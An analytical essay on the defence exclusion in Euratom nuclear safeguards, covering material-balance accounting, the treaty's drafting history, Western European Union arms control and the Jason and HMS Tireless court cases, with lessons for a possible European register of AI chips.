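# Defence exemptions in Euratom safeguards and in regional accounting for AI compute

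## What Euratom counts, and what an account of AI chips would count

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is the European organisation for civil nuclear energy. Six states signed its founding treaty in Rome in March 1957. It is legally separate from the European Union but shares its 27 members and its institutions. Under Euratom safeguards, the European Commission keeps account of the uranium, thorium and plutonium in the member states, using records and reports from the companies that hold them, and sends inspectors to check. The treaty excludes material in military use from these safeguards. This defence exclusion matters little for the 26 members without nuclear weapons. France has been the only member with nuclear weapons since Britain left in 2020.

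Researchers have proposed official records of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In Europe, armed forces and intelligence services would have reasons to stay out of such records, and EU rules on AI already exempt much of what they do. Euratom has kept accounts of nuclear material alongside weapons programmes for more than sixty years, so its experience is a natural place to look for how a defence exemption affects an account.

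### Declared use and peaceful use

Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) obliges the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". The test is whether the actual use matches the user's own declaration. An operator who declares uranium as fuel for a power station and then uses it for something else fails that test, even if nobody has come any closer to a weapon. On the wording of Article 77 alone, a user who declares a military use and keeps to it has diverted nothing.

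That article does not use the words "peaceful" or "civil", though the European Commission (2025), in a notice about its latest safeguards rules, described the task as ensuring that civil nuclear materials are not diverted. Article 84 separately exempts material from safeguards while it is being specially processed for defence and when it then goes to a military establishment.

Unlike Euratom, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its main mandate comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Every other party must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. For those states, the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to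 make nuclear weapons or other explosive devices, or "for purposes unknown". Moving material from one peaceful use to another is therefore not diversion, even if the operator had declared a different use to the Commission.

The IAEA verifies states' promises, whereas Euratom's duties fall on the people and companies that run installations. The Commission can punish them directly, with measures that range from a warning to the withdrawal of nuclear material.

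In the 26 members without nuclear weapons, both systems cover the civil stock under an agreement with the IAEA that entered into force in 1977. France has its own three-way agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, in force since 1981. It is a weaker type called a voluntary-offer agreement, which each of the five nuclear-weapon states has. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require these states to accept inspections, but they offered to, partly to answer the complaint that safeguards would burden every other country's nuclear industry but not their own. The state lists civil material or plants, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect.

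The IAEA can select just a few facilities. In Britain, it designated four facilities on two sites and carried out 37 inspections there, according to the *Safeguards annual report 2024* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national regulator. In a voluntary-offer state, the IAEA tries only to detect withdrawals of material from the selected facilities, other than those the agreement allows. It does not try to establish that the country has no undeclared material, which would make little sense in a state that acknowledges having nuclear weapons.

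A French civil plant can be under Euratom safeguards even if no IAEA inspector ever visits it. Euratom's coverage of civil material in France is compulsory and does not depend on an offer from France, although special rules apply to plants that handle both civil and defence material.

### Closing a material balance

Euratom accounts for nuclear material much as a warehouse accounts for stock. The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), in force since 6 July 2025. The basic unit is the *material balance area*, which may be a whole plant or part of one. The operator must be able to determine how much nuclear material crosses the area's boundary in each transfer and how much is inside at each check. Three further terms depend on this unit.

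The *physical inventory* is the sum of everything the operator measures, or estimates from measurements, as present in the area at a given time. The *book inventory* is the last physical inventory plus and minus all the changes recorded since. *Material unaccounted for* is the difference between the two. In the IAEA's notation

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. A positive result means that the operator found less than the books led one to expect.

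Take an invented area that holds plutonium:

| Line of the balance | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 100.0 |
| Increases (receipts) | +60.0 |
| Decreases (shipments) | −50.0 |
| Ending book inventory | 110.0 |
| Ending physical inventory | 109.6 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.4 |

Operators normally report changes in inventory every month. They take a physical inventory every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last one, and then have 30 days to submit the material balance. They measure in grams and keep separate balances for plutonium, thorium and each of four grades of uranium, so that a surplus of depleted uranium cannot offset a shortage of plutonium.

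The 0.4 kg shown as missing in the table is not necessarily a cause for concern. Where material exists in bulk, as a powder or a solution, every weighing and laboratory analysis carries an error, and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA therefore expects the balance at such a plant to differ from zero, and the test is whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain. The glossary's reference values for this error are standard deviations of 0.2 per cent for closing a balance at a uranium enrichment plant and one per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel.

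On a balance of 800 kg of plutonium, one per cent is 8 kg, which the IAEA calls a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount for which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. (The figure includes an allowance for losses in conversion and manufacture, so it is not the critical mass. For highly enriched uranium, the corresponding figure is 25 kg of uranium-235.) If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a plant of this size with nothing missing would show a shortage of 8 kg or more in about one year in six. Someone who removed 8 kg in small portions over the year could therefore hope that the loss would pass for measurement error. Inspectors call this diversion into MUF, and it is one reason why the IAEA uses seals and cameras as well as material accounting.

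Stocks pose the same problem of scale. France declared 113.7 tonnes of separated civil plutonium in its custody at the end of 2024, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts who track weapon-usable material. At 8 kg each, that is roughly 14,200 significant quantities, so a tenth of one per cent of the stock would be 14 of them. This calculation only illustrates scale, since inspectors can count and seal the containers in a store and need not re-measure the contents every year. But it does show that, for plutonium, a small exempt share is not reassuring on its own.

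Exempt material can leave a balance with or without a recorded transfer. If 10 of the 50 kg shipped in the table went to a weapons laboratory and the operator entered the shipment as a decrease, the books and the physical inventory would still differ by only 0.4 kg, and the Commission would know that 10 kg had moved to military use and when. The IAEA's accounting rules also list shipments to a "non-safeguarded (non-peaceful) activity" among the ordinary inventory changes. If the operator did not enter the shipment, the books would show 120 kg against a physical inventory of 109.6 kg, leaving 10.4 kg to explain. The civil account can therefore stay in order as material leaves it, provided that every transfer is recorded, but the balance does not show what the laboratory did with its 10 kg.

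### AI compute and a register of chips

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end chips built for data centres, not the processors in phones. A *cluster* is a group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. Operators usually put these chips in one large data centre because communication over distance wastes capacity, though the chips could in principle be far apart.

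A *training run* produces a model: a cluster works through a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers as it goes. This takes more compute than any other stage of development. The usual measure of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of work done, and FLOP per second measure the speed, so a cluster that runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP in a day.

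Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of AI's ingredients to oversee. Chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. A few firms dominate several steps of chip manufacturing, the chips' capacity can be measured, and a large cluster uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The paper includes an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium.

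A *compute register* would turn this into an official record of the chips, where they are and who operates them. Each entry would need at least the type of chip, a serial number, the owner, the operator, the site, and the dates of delivery, resale and scrapping. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips among their options for making AI development visible to governments. They offered it in February 2024 as an illustration, and they disagreed widely among themselves about which of their options, if any, were desirable. A register for a single region would be a narrower version. A hypothetical EU register could borrow Euratom's scheme almost unchanged. The data centre would be the balance area, deliveries and removals would be the inventory changes, and a yearly count of the racks would be the physical inventory.

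In one respect, AI chips would be easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate items, like the fuel assemblies at most reactors. Where material stays in item form, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for to be exactly zero, so measurement error cannot hide a loss. If the records list a chip that the inspector cannot find, either the records are wrong or the chip is gone.

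A register of chips would not show a change in how they are used. When plutonium goes into a warhead, it leaves the civil store, and an inspector can discover that it is missing. But a chip can work for a bank in the morning and an intelligence service at night without leaving its rack, and its entry in the register would stay the same. Detecting that change would require an account of the work as well as the hardware. Sastry and colleagues list this as a separate measure, in which cloud companies and AI developers would report the compute they use for training. Such reports are harder to verify than plutonium accounts in one basic way, because no inspector can take a physical inventory of last year's FLOP, whereas plutonium booked last year still exists somewhere, apart from known losses such as radioactive decay. An inspector could use the number of chips to calculate the most work a cluster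 could have done, but not to determine what the work was.

Chips also have no obvious significant quantity. The 8 kg figure for plutonium is based on what a bomb requires, which changes little from year to year. A threshold for chips would be a policy choice, and it would become outdated. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms and hardware among the limits of their approach, along with narrow models that need little compute but are still dangerous. They give specialised military AI as an example of a use too small for compute oversight to address. A small exempt share of Europe's chips might therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, and dividing the number of exempt chips by a fixed quantity would not show which.

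For plutonium, the civil and military figures can at least be compared. France declares its civil stock to a tenth of a tonne, while the figure for its military stock is an outside estimate. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* pages put French production of weapon-grade plutonium at 7 ± 1 tonnes and subtract about a tonne for nuclear tests, which leaves 6 ± 1 tonnes. World tables have the same division. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, who compile the tables for the 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, rely on estimates made for the panel and, for civil stocks only, also on annual declarations to the IAEA.

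On these figures the French military stock is about a twentieth of all the separated plutonium in the country. The estimate of that stock could be off by a tonne in either direction, or 125 significant quantities, which is far more than the rounding in the whole civil declaration. A chip register that exempted defence ministries and intelligence services would have exact entries for other holders, but outsiders would have to infer the exempt holdings from purchases, buildings and power lines. In both cases, exempting one class of holder from reporting leaves open what anyone can conclude from the total.

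## Article 84: what the 1957 treaty leaves out

The Euratom Treaty does not exempt any class of holder. As worded, it subjects an army or a weapons laboratory that holds uranium to the same safeguards as a power company until the uranium reaches one of two stages described in the third paragraph of Article 84.

### The wording

The first paragraph of Article 84 forbids discrimination in applying safeguards based on the material's intended use. The Commission may therefore be neither more lenient nor stricter with uranium because its holder wants it for a bomb. The second paragraph limits safeguards to the objectives of the treaty's safeguards chapter, which are to check that materials are used as declared and that the supply rules and any undertakings to outside countries are followed. Inspectors therefore have no mandate to hold back a weapons programme.

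Under the third paragraph of Article 84, safeguards "may not extend to materials intended to meet defence requirements" while they are "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose" or, after that processing, while they are in a military establishment "in accordance with an operational plan". The words "may not" limit the Commission's powers and give the state no choice, so a government could not waive the exclusion by inviting inspectors in.

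Under the text of Article 84, neither an intended defence use nor a military location is enough on its own to exempt material from safeguards. If a government earmarks uranium for warheads, even publicly, the uranium stays under safeguards until special processing begins. If intention were enough, the ban on discrimination by intended use would have very little effect. Ordinary reactor fuel stored at a naval base would also remain under safeguards, because nobody has specially processed it for defence.

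The safeguards chapter does not define special processing or an operational plan, and it does not say who decides whether either exists. Read literally, Article 84 would also put a finished weapon part back under safeguards while it waits at a civil factory, because the part is no longer being processed and is not yet in a military establishment. The drafters almost certainly did not want this.

The chapter has no special procedure for such disputes, but its general procedure could apply. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission must ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. The Court later ruled on whether the treaty covers military uses, and its ruling excluded much more than the text of Article 84 does.

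### From mine to warhead

Suppose a government buys 10 tonnes of natural uranium from a mine in a member state to make warheads, and says so from the start. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires the buyer to tell Euratom's supply agency, which has first claim on ores from the member states, what the uranium is for. The agency may not treat the order differently because it is for weapons, unless that use is unlawful or breaches a condition set by a supplier outside the Community.

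The table follows the uranium through the stages, on the text of the treaty alone.

| Stage | Under Euratom safeguards? | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ore and concentrate, already earmarked for warheads | Yes | Set by national law |
| Natural uranium in store before enrichment | Yes | Set by national law |
| Enrichment to weapon grade | Only if this is not yet special processing | The Community, if safeguards still apply |
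| Shaping of the metal into weapon parts | No | Set by national law |
| Finished parts waiting at a civil factory | Unclear | Unclear |
| Warhead at an air base under an operational plan | No | Set by national law |

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from its natural 0.7 per cent. Depending on how far it enriches the uranium, a plant that starts with 10 tonnes of natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste can produce about 1,110 kg of power-station fuel at 4 per cent or about 44 kg of weapon-grade uranium at 93 per cent. The 44 kg would contain 41 kg of uranium-235, more than one and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity.

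If special processing begins only when someone shapes the metal, the last entry in the Commission's books is 44 kg of weapon-grade uranium, and the Commission knows roughly what the weapons programme received. If enrichment counts as special processing, the last entry is 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which could have been enriched into either product.

Depleted uranium that nobody intends for defence falls outside the exclusion, so under the treaty's text it belongs in the civil account. If the operator entered 9,956 kg at 0.3 per cent, anyone who also had the feed entry could still find the weight and enrichment of the missing product by subtraction. A government that wanted to keep the size of its arsenal secret would have reason to withhold the waste entry too.

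### Ownership and secrecy

Article 86 of the treaty makes the Community the owner of special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. This does little to prevent military use. Ownership extends to material that is "subject to the safeguards", so material appears to leave Community ownership when Article 84 excludes it from safeguards. Until then, Article 87 gives the holder an unlimited right to use and consume the material, within the treaty's other obligations. The supply agency keeps a financial account of what each holder has. The treaty mentions entries for material that holders produce, import or hand back, but none for material that passes into defence.

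Mallard's *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)* (2010), a study of nuclear treaties based partly on archives, describes Euratom's ownership as formal property without property rights. In his account, the Commission could reclaim its rights only from a holder it had caught breaking the rules. He argues that the ownership clause nevertheless made Euratom look like a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. An outsider could reason that an owner with no military role would permit only peaceful uses.

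Articles 24 to 27 handle defence secrets differently, by giving a security grading to information whose disclosure could harm a member's defence interests. They cover results of the Community's own research programme and patent applications. If members disagree about the grading of research results, the highest grading that any of them requests applies. A state that wants a patent application kept secret must still notify the Commission, which passes the notification on to the other members under the same grading. Any compensation to the inventor is a matter for the state that asked for secrecy.

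These articles do not exempt anyone from nuclear accounting. Under the treaty, the Commission can hold military secrets about patents and research securely, but it cannot ask about material in the two excluded stages. If the treaty had applied the same method to material, it could have provided for a classified account of the military stock. The Council's 1958 security regulation under Article 24 is still in force, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) preserves it.

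### The bargain of 1955 to 1957

France had kept a military option open since 1945, when the ordinance creating its atomic energy commission, the CEA, gave the commission work in science, industry and national defence. Fouquet (2019), in *Nuclear Policy in the EU from a Legal and Institutional Point-of-View*, describes France as the only founding member that sought military nuclear power alongside civil use. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, almost three years after the treaty was signed.

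West Germany would not accept Euratom without a general common market, and its economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, openly opposed the project. France's five partners were more interested in American power reactors than in French ones. They also claimed equal rights for all members, while France insisted that equality must not hinder its weapons programme. Fouquet recounts that the dispute over Article 77 and the control of fissile material continued into the last months before agreement.

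French supporters of the treaty presented it at home as a limited arrangement. On 5 July 1956 Louis Armand, a senior figure at the CEA, told the National Assembly that the experts in Brussels had respected all the national programmes. He said that they expected the association to cover only 20 per cent of equipment and that research would remain independent.

The test of declared use could satisfy both sides, because it applied to every member in the same terms and left room for a French weapons programme. Mallard writes that the foreign ministers agreed on this test in secret, as a "control of conformity". He contrasts it with the "control of finality" practised by American inspectors, who checked whether the end use was military at all. He cites a 1960 Euratom Commission paper for the first phrase. That paper is better evidence of how the Commission understood its task by then than of what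 ministers said in 1957, but the wording of Article 77 supports his description.

Mallard also makes the larger claim that the drafters wanted Euratom to help a united Europe acquire nuclear weapons with American help. Part of his evidence is the French demand for a uranium enrichment plant, which he thinks "meant only one thing". That is too strong, because enriched uranium also fuels power stations, and Armand's speech presented enrichment as a race with American industry. Mallard's better argument is that France was pressing at the same time for power stations that ran on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment.

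The rest of his evidence is a series of secret military agreements. Raflik's *Arms control* dates the first to 17 January 1957, when the French and West German defence ministers signed a protocol at Colomb-Béchar in Algeria. The protocol covered all military programmes, including atomic ones, in very general terms. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but nothing stopped it from helping to make them in a neighbouring country. A three-way agreement with Italy followed on 25 November 1957.

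Fouquet concludes that these agreements are why Euratom never clearly governed military material. Only the January protocol could have had that effect, since the treaty was signed in March and the Italian agreement came eight months later. Fouquet also relies on Mallard here, so the two are not independent sources. The agreements show that France's largest partner was already interested in the weapons option before the treaty was complete, but not that anyone wrote Article 84 for a joint bomb.

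Mallard says that under Article 84 the United States lost what the French called its "right of pursuit", so American material sold to Germany for peaceful purposes could pass to France and end up in warheads. This conflicts with Article 77, which obliges the Commission to check compliance with safeguards undertakings to outside countries. If the United States attached a peaceful-use condition to its uranium, the Commission had to enforce it. The loophole existed only where the supplier had not set such a condition.

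### The agency that was to count the weapons

When the Euratom talks began, another organisation was already responsible for controlling weapons. Britain and the six future Euratom members belonged to Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation created by amendments to the Brussels Treaty in October 1954. Its Agency for the Control of Armaments had about 20 experts in Paris, who sent governments yearly questionnaires about their weapons and then inspected depots, factories and military units. According to Raflik, the main purpose was to reassure France about German rearmament without singling Germany out.

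The agency was also meant to deal with nuclear weapons. *Armaments control*, a collection of archive summaries from the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, includes a draft protocol of 13 October 1954. Under the draft, the WEU Council would decide by majority vote how many nuclear weapons a country could keep on the European mainland if it had not given them up. The following month the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that the agreements provided "an adequate method of controlling and limiting" the nuclear weapons of all participants (Hansard, 1954).

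In November 1956, while the Euratom Treaty was still under negotiation, the agency's director, Admiral Emilio Ferreri, warned WEU's secretary-general that it was difficult to separate civil from military nuclear production. He suggested that Euratom might join his agency in supervising the production of fissile material. Without such a link, Euratom would follow material up to special processing and the agency would count finished weapons on the mainland, but neither would check that the material leaving Euratom's accounts matched the weapons the agency counted.

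The agency never verified a French nuclear weapon. The first obstacle was the condition that triggered its powers. The Council was to fix stock levels only once a member had begun "effective production", and it relied on that member to report this. In November 1959 a British minister told Parliament that French weapons were "not yet in effective production", so there was nothing to refer to WEU (Hansard, 1959). In February 1962, two years after the first French test, Edward Heath, who spoke for the Foreign Office in the Commons, said that the Council had accepted French assurances that this stage had still not arrived, so the question of control did "not yet arise" (Hansard, 1962). That November Heath gave a slightly different reason, which was that nobody had notified the Council of effective production (Hansard, 1962).

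France had meanwhile begun to dispute the rule itself. In February 1961 its ambassador in London, Jean Chauvel, argued that circumstances had changed since 1954 because the United States now kept nuclear weapons on the continent beyond WEU's reach, so a ceiling would apply to France alone. In October 1962 his successor, Geoffroy Chodron de Courcel, wrote to the foreign minister that the other members were becoming more reluctant. According to the CVCE summary of the letter, he proposed that France immediately change its justification for deferring the rule, arguing instead that the rule discriminated against France.

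The agency also lacked the expertise to inspect nuclear weapons. In April 1959 France said that recruiting a nuclear expert was unnecessary and premature, although every other delegation wanted one. In November 1961 the agency said it urgently needed such an expert, and in its report for 1967 it recorded that it still had none. In July 1967 Courcel promised the agency full cooperation in inspecting French installations, except for atomic weapons.

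Britain was in a poor position to insist. It had kept its own territory outside the agency's remit, and it refused inspections of its stores on the mainland, arguing that they belonged to NATO. Still, a Foreign Office note of April 1966 listed seven French "sins" against WEU, including the refusal to submit nuclear weapons to control.

Even partial disclosure did not lead to verification. From 1975 France declared its units armed with Pluton, a short-range nuclear missile, in the yearly questionnaires, and the Council approved the numbers. But France refused an inspection of such a unit, and in 1979 the agency protested that other members accepted inspections of similar equipment. In its report for 1982, the agency stated that it still had no control over nuclear warheads.

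By then the British government had long since stopped presenting the agency as a control on nuclear weapons. In December 1968 a member of Parliament asked how Britain was making sure that West Germany kept its promise not to build them. The minister, Fred Mulley, conceded that the agency did not check atomic weapons, but said that all German nuclear activities were under Euratom safeguards (Hansard, 1968). That was a reasonable answer for Germany, which had no military stock, but it would not have worked for France, where the missing control was over the defence material that Article 84 exempts from those safeguards.

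### Price or privilege

One can read the defence exclusion as the concession that made any safeguards possible in a state that intended to build nuclear weapons. Much of the record fits this reading. France defended its weapons programme throughout the talks, and no historian cited here suggests that it would have signed a treaty that put the programme under inspection. In return, its partners obtained compulsory accounting for French civil material from the start, more than twenty years before France's agreement with the IAEA came into force. The narrow wording of the third paragraph also suggests a bargain. It keeps material intended for defence in the account until a late stage, whereas a drafter who only wanted to free the French military from Euratom could have exempted all of it.

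This reading treats the exclusion as a concession the other side made reluctantly. If Mallard is right, West Germany and Italy hoped to share in the weapons, so they had an interest in the exclusion too. Fouquet offers a more defensive German motive, that Bonn joined the secret cooperation so that France would not be alone in having a military use for fissile material. Either motive would make the partners less reluctant to accept the exclusion.

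The other reading treats Article 84 as a privilege for one member. The text names no country, and under the Euratom treaty any of the six could have used the exclusion in 1957. It became a privilege because other members gave up the activity it protected. West Germany had already promised not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, and Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had indicated in 1954 that they would make similar declarations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later closed the option to every member except France and, until it left, Britain.

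The treaty's exclusion is better explained as a concession made in the Euratom bargain, but that bargain did not free France from the WEU ceiling. France had accepted in 1954 that a majority of its allies would set a limit on its nuclear weapons in Europe, and Article 84 did not release it from that commitment because the article restricts only Euratom's safeguards. France escaped the limit later, by withholding first the notification and then the access that the control depended on.

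## The Jason reactor and HMS Tireless: the court puts military uses outside the treaty

Besides safeguards, the Euratom Treaty has a chapter on health and safety, which sets rules on radiation and radioactive waste and does not mention defence. Verdú Baeza (2006), in *TJCE*, notes with some surprise that for almost fifty years nobody directly asked the Court of Justice whether the treaty governed military uses of nuclear energy, not even over France's nuclear tests. The Court ruled in 2005 that it does not, in a case about Jason, a very small reactor, and applied the same ruling a year later to the damaged submarine HMS Tireless.

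### A reactor in Greenwich

Britain's Ministry of Defence ran the Jason reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, from 1962 to 1996. It used Jason for training and for research in support of the navy's nuclear submarines. The reactor produced 10 kilowatts of heat, and a large power-station reactor produces about 300,000 times as much.

Dismantling Jason left radioactive waste. Under Article 37 of the treaty, a member state must send the Commission general data on any plan to dispose of such waste, and the Commission assesses whether the disposal could contaminate another member state. Britain refused to send the data, and the Commission took it to court in February 2003 (Case C-61/03).

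The court's answer would also affect other British nuclear sites. The Commission was pursuing Britain over waste from Devonport, where a private company refitted and refuelled nuclear submarines, according to Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice* (2003). Agence Europe also reported that in October 2004 the Commission took a formal step towards a further case, over waste from the atomic weapons establishments at Aldermaston and Burghfield.

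In Britain, the High Court had already held in *Regina (Marchiori and Another) v Environmental Agency* (2001), a case about waste from the Trident nuclear weapons programme, that the treaty dealt only with civil waste. The Commission rejected that view. In December 2001 the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, replied in Hansard that the government's position had not changed.

### The arguments about Article 37

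The Commission argued from the purpose of Article 37, which is to protect other member states from contamination. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Commission called protection of the public against radiation "an indivisible objective" that had to extend to every source of danger. Waste from a naval reactor can pollute a neighbouring country's water just as waste from a civil one can. The Court had taken a similar view in 1991, in a case about limits on radioactive contamination of food after the Chernobyl accident. It held that the treaty's health rules aimed at consistent and effective protection against radiation, whatever its source.

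Britain replied that the whole treaty covered only civil uses, and France intervened on Britain's side. Both governments compared the Euratom Treaty with the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, later known as the EC Treaty, which the same six states had signed on the same day. The EC Treaty contained clauses to protect their defence interests. Article 223, for example, let a state withhold information if it considered disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. The Euratom Treaty has no general clause of this kind. The two governments found it inconceivable that the signatories had implicitly given up such protection in a field as sensitive as military nuclear energy. They argued that the only explanation was that the Euratom Treaty did not cover military activities.

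Leendert Geelhoed, the Advocate General (a member of the Court who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide), sided with the Commission. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that he advised that governments must disclose information about decommissioning military reactors unless doing so would compromise "the essential interests of national security". On his reading, Article 37 would have applied to the armed forces, with that exception.

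### How the Court reasoned

The Court, sitting as a Grand Chamber of 13 judges, rejected this advice on 12 April 2005. It reasoned partly from the preamble, in which the founders refer to the cause of peace, the prosperity of their peoples and the "peaceful development of atomic energy". The Court inferred that the signatories had wanted to emphasise the treaty's non-military character. The preamble is thin evidence for this, because in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* the phrase about peaceful development describes the international organisations with which Euratom hopes to cooperate, not Euratom's own work. The preamble also refers to eliminating hazards to the life and health of the public, and makes no exception for naval hazards.

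The Court's main argument was the one that Britain and France had made, and it ran as follows:

1. Applying the treaty to military installations, research programmes and other military activities could compromise the essential defence interests of the member states.
2. If the treaty did apply to them, it would contain rules on how a state could invoke and protect those interests, as the EC Treaty does.
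3. It contains no such rules.
4. Activities in the military sphere are therefore outside the treaty, and Article 37 did not oblige Britain to send the data.

The Court concluded from the lack of a military exception in the treaty that its rules do not cover military uses. It did not believe that states would have accepted such a risk to their defence without writing in some protection for themselves. Lawyers would usually draw the opposite conclusion from a general rule with no such exception. Stéphane Gervasoni, a French commentator cited by Verdú Baeza, noted that Britain and France could hardly have foreseen the result. He also thought it consistent with other recent judgments, in which the Court had treated national defence as in principle outside Community law.

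### A submarine in Gibraltar

HMS Tireless, a nuclear-powered Royal Navy submarine, reached Gibraltar in May 2000 with a leak in its reactor's cooling circuit, caused by a crack where two pipes met. The port was not classified for nuclear repairs, and the navy reclassified it only after the submarine had moored there. British rules for such repairs required a protection zone with a 10 km radius. Most of the people in that zone lived in Spain, where the British emergency arrangements did not apply.

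Environmental groups from both sides of the border complained to the Commission. It eventually brought a case, C-65/04, concerning Directive 89/618/Euratom, a 1989 law on informing the public about radiological emergencies. The Commission claimed that Britain had breached Article 5(3) by not telling the people of Gibraltar in advance which health measures would apply to them.

Britain at first argued that the treaty did not cover military uses, and that it had informed people anyway through a safety plan called GIBPUBSAFE, which it said was available in Gibraltar's public library. Verdú Baeza could find no institution of that name, and no copy of the plan in the libraries open to the public. By May 2002 Britain relied only on the first argument.

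Geelhoed was again the Advocate General, and he looked for a way to distinguish Tireless from Jason. Article 37 requires fairly full data about waste, from which an expert might work out something about a military reactor. The directive requires only general information, such as basic facts about radioactivity, how the alarm will be raised and what people should do. Posting GIBPUBSAFE to the people who might be affected would have been enough, and Geelhoed saw no threat to vital defence interests in doing so. He nevertheless advised the judges to dismiss the case. He concluded that the Court had deliberately chosen a categorical rule in Jason, and that a directive cannot apply more widely than the treaty article it is based on.

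The Court agreed in a short judgment on 9 March 2006. It needed to establish only that the source of the nuclear energy was military, which nobody disputed. It held that no provision of the treaty applies to military uses. A state that repairs a nuclear submarine therefore has no duty under the directive to tell people nearby what to do in an emergency.

Spain usually intervenes in cases that touch on Gibraltar, but it stayed out of this one. Verdú Baeza thinks its absence deprived the Court of the chance to consider what a state owes to people across a border. Britain and Spain settled part of the matter in letters, the last dated the day before the judgment. He calls their agreement insufficient because it left Britain free to repair nuclear submarines in Gibraltar without clear rules on informing the public.

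### What is left of Article 84

If every military use is outside the treaty, it is hard to see why Article 84 excludes defence material from safeguards, and why it does so only once special processing begins. On that reading, the clause seems to exempt something the treaty never covered. Lawyers generally avoid readings that make part of a text redundant.

Other articles also count against the Court's reading. Articles 24 to 27 set up a system of security gradings for defence secrets, so it is not quite true that the treaty has no rules for protecting defence interests. The drafters were also aware of the question of military uses. CVCE's *Note on the military uses of atomic energy* (1957), written by the negotiators' own secretariat less than two months before the signing, reviews the subject. Since the drafters then wrote a narrow exclusion into one chapter, they presumably meant the other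 chapters to apply without one.

In the Court's defence, none of these articles would have helped Britain in the Jason case. Article 84 limits inspections of material, and the security gradings cover research results and patents, so neither lets a state withhold data about waste. If the health chapter applied to the armed forces, a government would have to hand over whatever Article 37 requires, however sensitive, unless judges invented an exception. Geelhoed's test of essential security interests was in effect an invented exception, and it closely resembles the wording of the EC Treaty.

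The history also offers the Court some support. According to CVCE, the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, accepted in January 1957 that supervision would not apply to *facilities* involved in a member's national defence. This was broader than the clause the negotiators finally wrote, which concerns processed *materials*. The parties in the Jason case relied on the drafting papers, and the Court also interpreted the history. Lattanzi's *A Fresh Look at the 2005 Commission v. United Kingdom Judgment* (2023) uses the case to examine how judges and historians each establish what a treaty's signatories intended.

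The best way to reconcile Article 84 with the judgments is to read it as a rule about when material crosses from the civil to the military side. Jason needed no such rule because it was always a military reactor. Uranium, however, can spend years in a civil store before anyone turns it into a weapon. The judgments place military activities outside the treaty, but that does not settle when the uranium becomes part of a military activity. Under Article 84, this happens when special processing begins.

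This reading depends on a distinction between intending a military use and having begun one. If a government's decision to earmark uranium for warheads counts as military use, the uranium leaves the treaty at once and Article 84 becomes redundant. Otherwise, the Commission can keep inspecting the uranium until special processing begins. Neither judgment settles the question, since neither concerned material in a safeguarded stock. The second answer is more convincing because it gives effect to both the judgments and the text.

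The judgments settle the status of a finished weapon part still at a civil factory, which the wording of Article 84 leaves unclear. The part falls outside the treaty wherever it is, because it already belongs to a weapons programme.

### An exception and a limit of scope

Geelhoed's opinion in the Jason case would protect military secrets through an *exception*, meaning that the rule applies to the armed forces but the state may depart from it for a stated reason. The Court's judgment protects them through a *limit of scope*, meaning that the rule does not apply to the armed forces at all.

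When a state relies on an exception, a court can check its reason. The state must first claim the exception, which puts on record that it is withholding something. It must then connect the specific information to a specific interest, and the court can ask whether disclosure would do harm. An exception can also carry conditions. The EC Treaty, for example, lets members take measures to protect their arms industries, but the measures must not distort competition in products that are not specifically military. How closely a court can look depends on the wording. A clause that protects whatever a state "considers" essential to its security gives the state far more discretion than one that requires proof of harm.

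Because military uses fall outside the treaty's scope, the court has only to decide whether the activity is military. An exception of the kind Geelhoed had proposed for Jason would probably have failed in the Tireless case, because Britain could hardly call a plan secret while claiming that the plan was in a library. Since the treaty did not apply, Britain did not have to show that its silence served any defence purpose, and it made no difference that the information was harmless.

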